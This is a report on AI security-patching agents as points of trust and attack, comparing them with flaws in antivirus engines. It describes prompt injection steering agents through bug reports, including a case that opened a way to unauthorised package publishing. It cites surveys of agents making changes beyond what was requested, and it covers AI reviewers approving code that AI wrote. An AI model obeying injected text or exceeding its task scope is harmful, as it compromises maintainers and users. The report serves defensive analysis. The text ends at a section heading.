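# AI security agents that patch code as concentrated points of trust and attack

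## What patching agents are and what write access allows

A patching agent is an AI system that writes code changes to fix security flaws and can run tools while doing so. It is a type of language-model agent, which *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines by what happens after the model produces text. An agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result and adjusts its next step, often many times, until it finishes the task or runs out of attempts, whereas a chatbot stops after one answer. Patching agents are appealing mainly because one agent can work on flaws in many codebases at once.

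The qualities that make patching agents appealing also make them a security concern. A patching agent may combine a long reach, meaning that one tool, key or update can change many codebases or machines, with permission to alter what it protects. People also get used to accepting its changes because most of them have been fine. Combining broad reach, high permission and routine trust in one tool may make it more valuable to attackers than other targets and spread a single mistake further. In May 2026, the US cyber-defence agency CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents in general (CISA, 2026). The risks it names include privilege escalation (a program ending up with more power than anyone meant to give it) and gaps in accountability.

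### One flaw, from report to release

Suppose a program that opens pictures crashes on a malformed file, and an attacker could exploit the crash to take control of the machine. The program's code is stored in a repository, a shared store of files and their change history.

A patching agent starts with a report, from a person or an automated tester, that describes a crash and usually includes the file that causes it. The agent needs only read access to study the report and the code, and this access does not let it change the code. Read access is still a risk because a report on an unrepaired flaw also shows how to attack everyone who runs the program.

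Next, the agent looks for the cause and tries a repair. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), for example, receives the crash report and the source code for the 20 most likely locations of the fault. It has tools for browsing the code and replacing text in a file, as well as a verifier. After each edit, the verifier compiles the project with a memory-error detector switched on, replays the input that caused the crash, and runs the project's own tests. If any check fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends as soon as a patch passes all three checks. The agent works in a fresh copy of the code, so a bad edit doesn't change the original.

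Many coding agents are much less restricted. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that coding assistants run commands, install other people's software and call outside services, and that developers' machines typically have elevated privileges. Permission to run commands is separate from any permission over the repository. Whoever holds it can change anything the user account on that machine can reach, and can read any passwords stored there. The usual way to limit this access is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from secrets and other systems.

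After writing a patch, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that someone with authority must accept before it takes effect. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, an agent needs only read access to send a pull request from a separate copy of the project, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. It can then change only its own proposal. Some agents instead work inside the repository, under extra rules. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes one that can push code only to branches (parallel versions of the code) reserved for it.

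The pull request normally sets off the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software when its code changes. Files in the repository list the pipeline's steps, and the pipeline often holds secrets, such as the credentials for publishing the finished program. Testing a proposed change means running it, so a stranger's code may run alongside those secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the Copilot agent counts as an outside contributor and its pipeline runs wait for a human to approve them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off that wait to get test results sooner. Anyone who can edit the pipeline's files can change which checks run and what happens to the secrets, which is more power than testing requires.

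If the tests pass, a maintainer (someone who decides what the project accepts and releases) reads the change and merges it into the main branch. Anyone with permission to merge can change the code that every later version is built on. A project can protect its main branch by requiring an approving review before a merge, and on GitHub only an administrator can remove that protection or merge without the review. When Copilot writes the change, the person who asked for it cannot also approve it.

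Users get a merged fix only after the project publishes a release and their machines install it, often automatically. Someone with permission to publish can therefore alter what users run without touching the source code, and reviewing the source would not reveal the change. SLSA, a project that sets standards for software integrity, describes such an attack on Codecov, a code-testing company, in its guide *Supply chain threats*. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded Codecov's tool.

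### Four levels of permission

The steps above come down to four levels, which differ mainly in how many other people stand between the holder and the user.

| Level | What the holder can alter | Who must still act before users are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Nothing, though the holder can copy code and learn of unrepaired flaws | Someone who writes, merges and releases a change |
| Propose a change | A separate branch or copy, and the text of the pull request | A maintainer who merges, then whoever releases |
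| Merge a change | The main version of the code | Whoever releases, unless the pipeline publishes merged code by itself |
| Publish a release | The program that users install | Nobody, where updates install automatically |

The common phrase "write access" does not distinguish between the rows in the lower half of this table. It means permission to change a repository's files, branches or releases. GitHub has a single "write" role, which lets its holder push code, merge pull requests, edit the pipeline and its secrets, create releases, publish packages and dismiss warnings from GitHub's code scanner. So an organisation that gives an agent's account this role just so it can push a branch also lets it publish, unless somebody adds further rules. Protecting the main branch helps control merging but does not limit the role's other powers.

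Programs can receive narrower permissions than people do. A service that works on many customers' code usually connects as an app, which its maker registers once and each customer installs. GitHub gives a new app no permissions by default. The customer sees and grants the permissions the app requests, and editing pipeline files requires a separate permission from editing other code. A maker can therefore build an agent that proposes repairs but cannot edit pipeline files.

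### Tokens and app private keys

A token is a digital credential that lets a program act with set permissions, usually for a limited time. The tokens GitHub issues for an installed app expire after an hour. According to GitHub's documentation, each token covers every repository and permission the customer granted to the app, unless the app's maker requests less. Someone who steals a token can use it to access that one customer's account until it expires.

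An app's private key is the long-lived secret with which a service proves its identity and obtains tokens for every customer. GitHub advises app makers that the key grants access to every account where the app is installed, and that an attacker who reads it can keep logging in as the app. It calls the key "the single most valuable secret for a GitHub App". Tokens expire after an hour, but a thief with the key can make new ones until the maker deletes it. The thief is still limited to the permissions that customers granted, so a stolen key for a read-only app lets the thief read a great deal of code but not change it. If the app has write access, the thief could alter all of those repositories. A flaw in the AI code reviewer CodeRabbit exposed a key of roughly this kind.

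### Prompt injection

An attacker without a key may still be able to use prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers largely fixed it by specifying in advance which part of a request is the command and which part is data. A language model has no such division, because it reads everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and filtering make an attack harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

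He advises limiting the damage instead, by assuming that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. This matters more for patching agents than for most software because they have to read bug reports and code written by strangers. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that runs inside a build pipeline may also inherit the pipeline's token and secrets. The team scanned 13,392 pipeline workflows that use AI tools and confirmed 496 cases, a little under 4%, in which an outsider's text could steer the agent or a later step. The worst an outsider could do depends on that workflow's permissions.

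### Three routes to harm

A trusted tool can do harm if an attacker takes it over, if its input misleads it, or if it makes a mistake. In a takeover, the attacker seizes the tool or its credentials. According to SLSA's summary, the attackers of the software company SolarWinds got into its build system and added malicious behaviour to each build. An attacker can also mislead a tool through its input while its owner still controls it. Wang and colleagues cite the coding assistant Cline, where text in a bug report misled an agent in the pipeline and opened a way to publish an unauthorised package. Even without an attacker, an agent can make a mistake, for instance by rewriting code that nobody asked it to touch.

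These routes can overlap. The Cline case began as deception and ended with an outsider able to publish, which is effectively a takeover. The routes are still worth distinguishing because guarding a key doesn't protect the agent from a misleading bug report, and neither guarding keys nor checking bug reports helps when the agent is simply wrong.

Takeover and deception also call for different evidence than error does. For takeover and deception, the evidence should show how many codebases an attacker would gain, what they could change there, how long the change would pass as normal, and what attackers have actually targeted. Any claim that an agent is worth more to attackers also requires a comparison with other targets. A maintainer's own account, a build service or a small package that thousands of programs include can each enable a supply-chain compromise without any AI involved. Such an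 attack reaches many victims by altering software or a service they already trust. For error, the evidence should show how often a wrong patch gets through the checks and how many codebases receive it before someone notices.

### How much permission developers grant

In February, UpGuard (2026) reported on 18,470 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the actions that the agent may take without asking. In 19.7% of the files the agent could push code to a repository, and in 22.2% it could delete files. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. UpGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) notes that the company's products include one for finding overly broad permissions.

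UpGuard's press release described this as "one in five developers" granting unrestricted access, which is more than the files can support. Developers normally keep these files on their own machines, so the sample includes only people who published theirs, who may be less careful than most. An agent allowed to push without asking also can't necessarily change the main version, because a protected branch still blocks pushes from accounts with the ordinary write role. In a personal project without that protection, nothing else stops the push. Finally, the count is for a general coding agent, and patching agents may run under stricter settings.

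*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset on agents in build pipelines, covers 9,265 workflows that called or configured coding agents in early October 2026. Among workflows where a bug report or comment triggers the agent, 85% restrict who can trigger it, but only 19% specify the token's permissions. The rest use default permissions, which may be narrow or broad, so the 19% figure doesn't show how much access the agents have. About 6% of the workflows implement code changes, while most review code or sort incoming reports.

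Human approval is supposed to make up for broad permissions, and Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive security agents often depend on it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% named changes beyond the request as a reason for stepping in, which suggests that such errors are common. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and the share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Developers who inspected the line-by-line differences in a change were less likely to approve changes to pipeline and production settings, or requests to read secrets, without close review.

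## Today's patching programmes and who approves their changes

The settings files and survey answers above come from developers who use general coding agents. The large programmes that repair security flaws in open-source software mostly have less permission than those agents. They reach many projects at once, but as of late 2026 they send reports and patches to maintainers, who decide what to merge. Agents that companies install in their own repositories often have more access, and some companies now let an AI system approve changes.

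### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

CodeMender, Google DeepMind's patching agent, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months (Mitchell, 2025, *Google Cloud Security launches CodeMender for bug fixes*). Human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it, so each change needed approval from someone at Google and then from a maintainer. The rate was about three fixes a week, slow enough for people to read each one properly.

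In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has tested open-source programs since 2016 by feeding them malformed input to trigger crashes. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), when OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw, it passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then tests the patch in a sandbox and attaches it to the vulnerability report if it passes. For now, the integration covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects.

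Attaching a patch to a report requires no permissions on the project's repository. The maintainer can use the patch, rewrite it or ignore it. But CodeMender has access to private details of unfixed flaws.

Eligible projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz get the patches by default and can opt out. Google doesn't send them to projects whose rules restrict AI-written code. Google engineers also review the proposed patches, but Kilian and Ingram call this "a temporary measure during this beta phase". A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, and if Google drops that review, the maintainer will be the only person who has to look at the patch before it is merged.

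### Patch the Planet

OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 with Trail of Bits, a security company. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a process that involves more human work than CodeMender's. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, then use OpenAI's models to search the code. Trail of Bits staff check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, reproducing the evidence, removing duplicates and reassessing the severity. They submit patches the way each project prefers, and its maintainers decide which to deploy.

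Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the first week the team worked on 19 projects and opened 64 pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 37. These figures are a poor measure of how well AI repairs security flaws, because many of the pull requests added tests, tools or features, and the tally leaves out work that went through private channels. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours of getting the reports.

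Some of the proposals touched sensitive systems. For python.org, which distributes the Python language, the team added a security scan to the build pipeline and proposed patches to the release tools. A bad change to release tools could affect many users even if its author had no permission to merge it, so the maintainer's review matters more for such a change than for an extra test.

### Project Glasswing's figures

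In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find and repair flaws in widely used software. For open-source projects, the models read the code and flag suspected flaws. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce them, and confirmed flaws go to the maintainers, who write or accept a fix and release it. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this outside check.

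The programme finds suspected flaws much faster than anyone fixes them, but Anthropic's records differ on how many have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, took the second number from Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's summary dashboard (2026) for the same day, 2 November, lists 629 as patched.

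The same mismatch existed two months earlier, as Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity also wrote VulnCheck's November count.

| | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

By the ledger, fixes had nearly stopped, with 15 in two months. By the dashboard, they had grown by about half.

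The two records agree on almost everything else. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, splits VulnCheck's count into 217 fixed findings and 4,866 that were reported to maintainers but not marked fixed. The total is 5,083 reports, against 5,087 on the dashboard, so the dispute is about the status of some 400 findings that maintainers have already received. Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until the maintainer's private repair period ends. It may also withhold the "fixed" label, but this is a guess. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by 11 November.

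Anthropic has explained the duplicates, which VulnCheck also criticised. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered that many of its reported findings were copies of its other findings, and it stopped counting them. The page does not address the gap in fixes.

The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck's tracker lists 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. A catalogue entry doesn't prove a fix exists, but the difference suggests the ledger is out of date.

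Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, which is also misleading because the 37,966 includes every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 629 had a known patch. That is about 12%, still a small share, and it leaves more than 4,400 without one.

Some of those reports will never need a patch. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic includes in that rate duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Maintainers can be much stricter. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. He had yet to assess the other nine. Results from one project may not be typical.

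The most valuable thing an attacker could take from Glasswing may be its list of unpublished findings. The programme cannot merge code into the projects it scans, but someone who copied the list would learn of thousands of possible ways into widely used software. Many would be false or trivial, and the attacker would have to sort them, as the maintainers do now.

### Why a backlog encourages automatic approval

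Finding flaws now takes little effort, but checking them still takes a person's time. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The company responded by making human review optional. Projects that join its new service, OSS Scanner, get reports straight from the model. These reports come with proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*.

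This moves the checking to maintainers, who are often short of time already. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that many projects are overwhelmed by reports, and it recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified, serious ones. When a maintainer has a long queue of reports, each with a patch that passes the tests, an obvious way to save time is to let the tests or another AI system decide which patches to accept.

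There is a reasonable case for faster patching, because a flaw stays open to attack until users install a fix, and other people may find it in the meantime. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that the affected projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that others do find the same bugs. Techstrong Learning's *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* (2026), an announcement for a sponsored webinar, describes a new vendor sales pitch in which AI "ships the fix too", and links its appeal to backlogs of confirmed bugs.

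However, automatic approval would clear only part of this backlog, because most of Glasswing's findings still need someone to check whether they are real. An organisation that merged patches for unverified findings would be changing working code to fix problems that may not exist. The aiohttp maintainers acted within hours, without automation, once they had reports they could trust.

### Agents inside company repositories

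Customers give commercial patching agents access to their private code. Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, launched a set of these agents in August 2026. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one agent that finds flaws, another that picks out the exploitable ones, and a third that drafts and tests a fix and opens a pull request for a developer to approve. The company wants fixes deployed within hours of discovery instead of weeks, which would leave the developer less time to review them.

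Anthropic sells a similar product. *Claude Security* describes an agent that writes a patch and creates a branch ready for review, and Anthropic promises that "Nothing ships without your approval." The agent has to push that branch to the customer's repository, so the customer's branch rules have to keep unapproved patches out of the main version. CodeRabbit also depended on access its customers had granted.

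Both products let the customer's developers decide whether to merge a patch. But a customer can change its rules, and since September 2026 several products have made it easier to replace the human approver.

### Merging without a person

GitHub now lets its AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the number a repository requires before a merge. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, reports that the feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, for example allowing it for documentation but not login code. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds a new commit. Shortly before this, GitHub extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from bots and from Copilot's own coding agent, so Copilot can review code that it wrote.

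Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched on 23 November, divides the work among several agents. One reviews pull requests, and another, PR Steward, pushes fixes for failing tests and review comments. A third, Claude Approvals, can approve the result if the customer's policy allows it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*, notes that Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge, and that GitHub's branch rules still determine what can be merged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the approving agent reads its policy from the repository's default branch, normally the main version, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. The policy can't take test results into account, so a customer who wants tests to pass before a merge has to require that separately.

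Claude Ship also has a version that runs on a developer's own machine. Anthropic's software blocks this version from merging or approving changes when it acts alone, but the agent uses the developer's GitHub sign-in. If the developer can merge changes, anyone who takes over the machine and gets around the block can too. Limiting the GitHub account's permissions would give stronger protection.

Approving a change is one step short of merging it. The monitoring company Dash0 sells a tool called AutoMerge, but Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes it as scoring pull requests and approving those that meet the customer's rules. It starts in a trial mode that only posts its decision as a comment. Whether a person still has to merge an approved change depends on how the customer has set up the repository.

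Meta's RADAR system is the clearest case of merging code without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) explains that AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code while the share of changes that got a timely review fell. RADAR first filters changes by who or what wrote them, then applies fixed rules and a risk score. A language model reviews the remaining changes, and RADAR merges those that qualify after final automatic checks. The paper reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, or about 62%.

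Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause less trouble whoever approves them. The figures show that a large company can automate the easy part of code review. They are much weaker evidence about patches to memory handling or login code, where a small mistake may create a new vulnerability. The threshold for "low risk" can also change. When Meta relaxed the cut-off on its risk score from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR's approval rate rose to 60%.

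InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer called GreenLight approve pull requests from its maintainers. The system covers only people the project already trusts, but that restriction would not help much against an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account.

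There is little public evidence that anyone lets an agent write and merge security patches with no human involved. Meta's figures cover code changes in general, and the approval products let customers do this but don't show how many have. None of the three open-source programmes has permission to merge on its own. As of December 2026, the agents with the widest reach can only propose changes. Systems that can approve or merge changes generally work within one company or project at a time, although a vendor may run the same system for many customers.

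The table below shows who acts at each of the four permission levels.

| Programme | Read | Propose a change | Merge a change | Publish a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz | Public code and private crash details | Agent attaches a patch to a report; Google engineers review it during the beta | Maintainers | Maintainers |
| Patch the Planet | Project code and unpublished findings | Trail of Bits engineers submit patches | Maintainers | Maintainers |
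| Project Glasswing and OSS Scanner | Public code and unpublished findings | Anthropic or outside firms send reports, some with proposed fixes | Maintainers | Maintainers |
| Harness and Claude Security | Customer's private code | Agent creates a branch or pull request | Customer's developers | Customer |
| Copilot code review | Customer's code | People, bots or Copilot's coding agent | Copilot's approval can count; branch rules decide | Customer |
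| Claude Ship | Customer's code | One agent pushes fixes to a pull request | Another agent can approve; branch rules decide | Customer |
| PyTorch GreenLight | Public code | PyTorch maintainers | AI reviewer can approve maintainers' changes | Maintainers |
| Meta's RADAR | Meta's code | Meta's developers and coding agents | RADAR merges low-risk changes itself | Meta |

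## Antivirus engines attacked through the files they scan

Patching agents are too new to have much of a history of attacks, but antivirus software has been widely installed, highly privileged and routinely trusted for more than twenty years. Its engine opens files and decides whether they are malicious. Attackers can supply files for the engine to scan, so a flaw in the engine can let them take over a machine when it scans one.

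### Why the engine is exposed

An antivirus engine has to read every type of file that might hide malware, including documents, archives and installers. Each format needs its own parser, the code that works out how a file is laid out. Many programs also arrive "packed", or compressed in a way that changes their appearance, so vendors write unpackers to reverse the compression. Ormandy (2016), a member of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls this code hugely complicated and a continuing source of vulnerabilities. The team had already found such vulnerabilities in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

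A typical flaw is a buffer overflow. The engine sets aside memory for part of a file, but that part holds more data than expected, and the engine writes the excess over adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess data can sometimes make the engine run the attacker's own code.

The engine also opens files automatically. An advisory from Microsoft (2017) lists several ways to get a hostile file scanned, such as putting it on a website, emailing it or uploading it to a server that hosts other people's files. If automatic scanning is off, the attacker only has to wait for the next scheduled scan.

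Finally, the engine needs high privileges to inspect the whole machine. Microsoft's runs as LocalSystem, a Windows account with almost complete control of the computer, and code that hijacks the engine gets the same control. *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (Stevens, 2018) explains that the engine's large amount of code means many potential bugs in a process with high privileges. Vendors can't easily give up any of this, because a scanner that skipped difficult formats or couldn't see protected files would miss malware.

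### The Witty worm, 2004

The Witty worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, spread through security products from the US company Internet Security Systems (ISS), including its RealSecure line and the BlackICE firewall. These products inspected network traffic instead of files, but they had the same kind of weakness as antivirus engines. The module that interpreted messages from the chat service ICQ contained buffer overflows, so an attacker could send a malformed message and take over the machine checking it.

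The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004 and announced it with ISS ten days later, when fixed versions were available. The Witty worm appeared the next day. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked it through traffic sent to a large block of internet addresses that almost no machines used, where nearly any incoming traffic signals a problem. They counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. After about 45 minutes, the worm had reached most of the machines it could infect.

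Each infected machine sent out thousands of copies, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and then repeated both steps. Writing directly to the disk normally requires administrator-level rights, so the worm almost certainly had them. Half the infected machines had stopped sending copies within twelve hours, which Shannon and Moore attributed mainly to disk damage.

They estimated that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines, because a machine that changes its address can be counted more than once. Mikko (2004), in the F-Secure antivirus company's post *Witty once more*, argued that the number was too low because some machines crashed before anyone could see them and others were behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing traffic. Even five times the estimate would be fewer than the 75,000 to 100,000 machines infected by Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software the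 year before.

The cause of the worm's fast start is also disputed. Shannon and Moore thought the attacker must have begun with a list of vulnerable machines or with machines already under the attacker's control. Errata Security (2014) offers another explanation: the US Department of Defense owned about a fifth of all internet addresses and used ISS products to monitor many of them. A monitoring system reads traffic meant for other machines, so a random message to any address it watched could infect it, which would explain why the worm spread so quickly at first.

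### Symantec's shared engine, 2016

In 2016, Ormandy found several buffer overflows and other memory errors in the engine that Symantec used across its products. Fortune (2016) counted 17 affected enterprise products and eight sold under the Norton brand, with millions of users. The flaws gave an attacker the highest privileges on every type of machine. On Windows, some of the unpacking code ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

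The engine intercepted files as they arrived, so an attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient didn't have to open it. Ormandy warned that a worm could use such a flaw to take over all of a company's computers. One bug at first seemed to affect only customers who had chosen the most aggressive scanning mode. Ormandy then found that certain files made the engine switch to that mode by itself, so a file's sender could influence how the engine examined it.

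Symantec's engine also included open-source code that the company had not updated for at least seven years, and dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in that code affected its products. Symantec fixed the flaws quickly after Ormandy reported them, but some products could not update automatically, so administrators had to update them manually. Ormandy built a reliable attack to show that the flaws could be exploited, but did not report any use by criminals.

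### Microsoft's engine, 2017

Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw in Microsoft's engine on 6 May 2017. Microsoft released an emergency fix two days later, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). A crafted file could corrupt the engine's memory during a scan and give an attacker LocalSystem privileges.

Microsoft's advisory lists 12 affected products or groups of products, from Windows Defender to its Exchange mail servers. This list understates the flaw's reach, because the engine was on by default in Windows 8, 8.1 and 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Patches Malware Protection Engine Vulnerability*. When Microsoft published the advisory, it had no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

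The engine's automatic updates also made the repair fast. Microsoft expected the fix to reach most machines within 48 hours without any action by their owners. In 2004, ISS customers had about a day to hear of the flaw and install a new version themselves, and Shannon and Moore concluded from the Witty worm that security could not depend on users doing this. Automatic updates remove that dependence, but they can spread a harmful update just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

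### Moving the file reader into a sandbox

A fast fix helps only after someone has reported the flaw. In October 2018 Microsoft introduced a more lasting protection by letting Defender run its riskiest code in a sandbox. Microsoft described splitting the software into a low-privilege process, which handles risky work such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives, and a process with full privileges, which does the work that requires them. An attacker who exploits a parser should control only the low-privilege process.

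Separating the scanner into a sandboxed process and a privileged one was hard because the two have to work together constantly. Slow file checks slow the whole machine, so Microsoft had the sandboxed process request only the data it needed. Both processes share malware descriptions that neither can alter while running. The sandboxed process also can't start new scans, so an attacker inside it can't use them to trigger more work in the privileged process.

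Microsoft left the repair of infected files in Defender's privileged process, separate from the part that reads hostile files. Repair means restoring a program on the user's disk to its original state, and an attacker who hijacked a file reader with that power could change the program in some other way.

Even with a sandbox, an attacker may find a second flaw that allows an escape, or attack the privileged process directly. A hijacked file reader could probably also report that a malicious file is clean. Where the sandbox is off, scanning runs in the privileged process, and Microsoft's current documentation still includes instructions for administrators to turn it on.

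### Flaws found in 2026

Researchers are still finding the same kinds of bugs. In May, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a buffer overflow in its engine that an attacker could trigger when Defender scanned a file it had already quarantined as malicious. The attacker would first have to persuade a user to take several steps. In July, Microsoft disclosed an arithmetic error in the same engine. It rated both flaws critical and knew of no attacks using either when it disclosed them.

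ClamAV, a free scanner from Cisco that mostly checks email, shows how a scanner's privileges affect the severity of its flaws. *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit* (gHale, 2026) describes a batch of flaws announced in December, most of them in code that reads particular file formats. They let an outsider crash or stall the scanner by sending it a crafted file or link. Cisco rates them high on Windows, where the scanner runs with high privileges, and medium on Linux and Mac, where it doesn't. Cisco made the same distinction in August for seven earlier flaws. Two of those had public exploit code, but SC Media UK's *Cisco warns of seven ClamAV flaws impacting Secure Endpoint Connector* reports no evidence of attacks.

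Criminals have attacked Defender this year, and the best-documented case involved BlueHammer, a flaw in how Defender controls access, rather than a booby-trapped file. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33825* (2026), someone who already has an account on the machine can use the flaw to gain higher privileges. TechSpot reports that the security firm Huntress saw attackers using it before a fix was available. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 22 April and had confirmed its use in ransomware attacks by July. According to Paganini's *CISA Warns BlueHammer Flaw Is Now Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* (2026), Huntress also saw attackers use two other recently published flaws, RedSun and UnDefend, in the same period.

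*New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September someone released another exploit, ShieldCrash, which gave full system privileges even on machines with that month's patches. When Microsoft announced the sandbox in 2018, it said it had seen no attacks aimed at Defender. That is no longer true, and a sandbox around the file reader would probably not have stopped BlueHammer, because the weakness was not in reading files.

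### Whether antivirus did more good than harm

One could reply that antivirus software has prevented far more harm than its flaws have caused. This is compatible with Ormandy's 2016 view that antivirus is "a significant tradeoff" because it gives attackers more code to attack.

The recorded harm is fairly small for software this common. Witty damaged around 12,000 machines. The Symantec and Microsoft flaws could have affected millions, but there is no report of attackers using them before the fixes. BlueHammer has had victims, though nobody has published a count, and the attackers who used it already had some access to the machines. These records probably miss some cases, since an attacker who controls the scanner is well placed to avoid detection. Witty was easy to notice because it flooded the internet and destroyed disks.

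The benefit is harder to measure. Microsoft says Defender protects customers from malware every day and that independent testers confirm its quality. But counting the malicious files a product catches doesn't measure how much damage they would have done. Some would have failed anyway, and other defences would have stopped some of the rest. Estimating the harm prevented would require comparing similar machines with and without antivirus, but people who install it may also be more careful in other ways.

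The reply is probably right about the past, since attacks on antivirus engines have caused little known harm. It is less convincing about rare, very large attacks. A worm that exploited a default Windows component could do more damage in an afternoon than all the known cases together, and years without one are only weak evidence that it won't happen. The reply also doesn't justify any particular level of privilege. ClamAV scans files on Linux and Mac with lower privileges, so users can keep much of the benefit with less risk.

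### How far the likeness to patching agents goes

Like an antivirus engine, a patching agent has to read material from strangers. It may even face literally the same danger, because when it replays a crash file to test a repair, an attacker could have designed that file to take over the machine running the test.

Patching agents resemble antivirus engines less consistently in their high privilege and wide installation. Their permissions vary widely, and an agent that only attaches patches to reports has far less power than an antivirus engine. The 2016 and 2017 flaws mattered so much because many products shared one engine. Many patching agents could likewise share one underlying model, and misleading text that works on one customer's agent might work on others.

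The main difference is that maintainers can take as long as they need to review an agent's patch before it takes effect. When a crafted file hijacks an antivirus engine, the harm happens while the engine is reading the file, before it has produced any result a person could check. However, reviewing the patch doesn't cover the commands the agent runs while preparing it, which take effect immediately.

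Patching agents are also harder to fix than antivirus engines, and harder to split into isolated parts. Microsoft could fix one coding error in two days, but developers have no comparable fix for prompt injection. Microsoft could also separate the code that reads hostile files from the code that changes the user's programs. In a patching agent, the model that reads the bug report usually writes the patch as well. A sandbox can protect the machine the model runs on, but the patch is meant to leave the sandbox, and a misled model can make the patch itself harmful.

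## Harmful security updates from cPGuard and CrowdStrike

Automatic updates can deliver a harmful change as fast as a repair. On 2 November 2026, an attacker took over the updates of cPGuard, a security tool for web servers, and used them to send malware to its customers. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows machines with an update its own staff had written. In both cases, customers' machines installed the update automatically.

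### How the attacker reached cPGuard's updates

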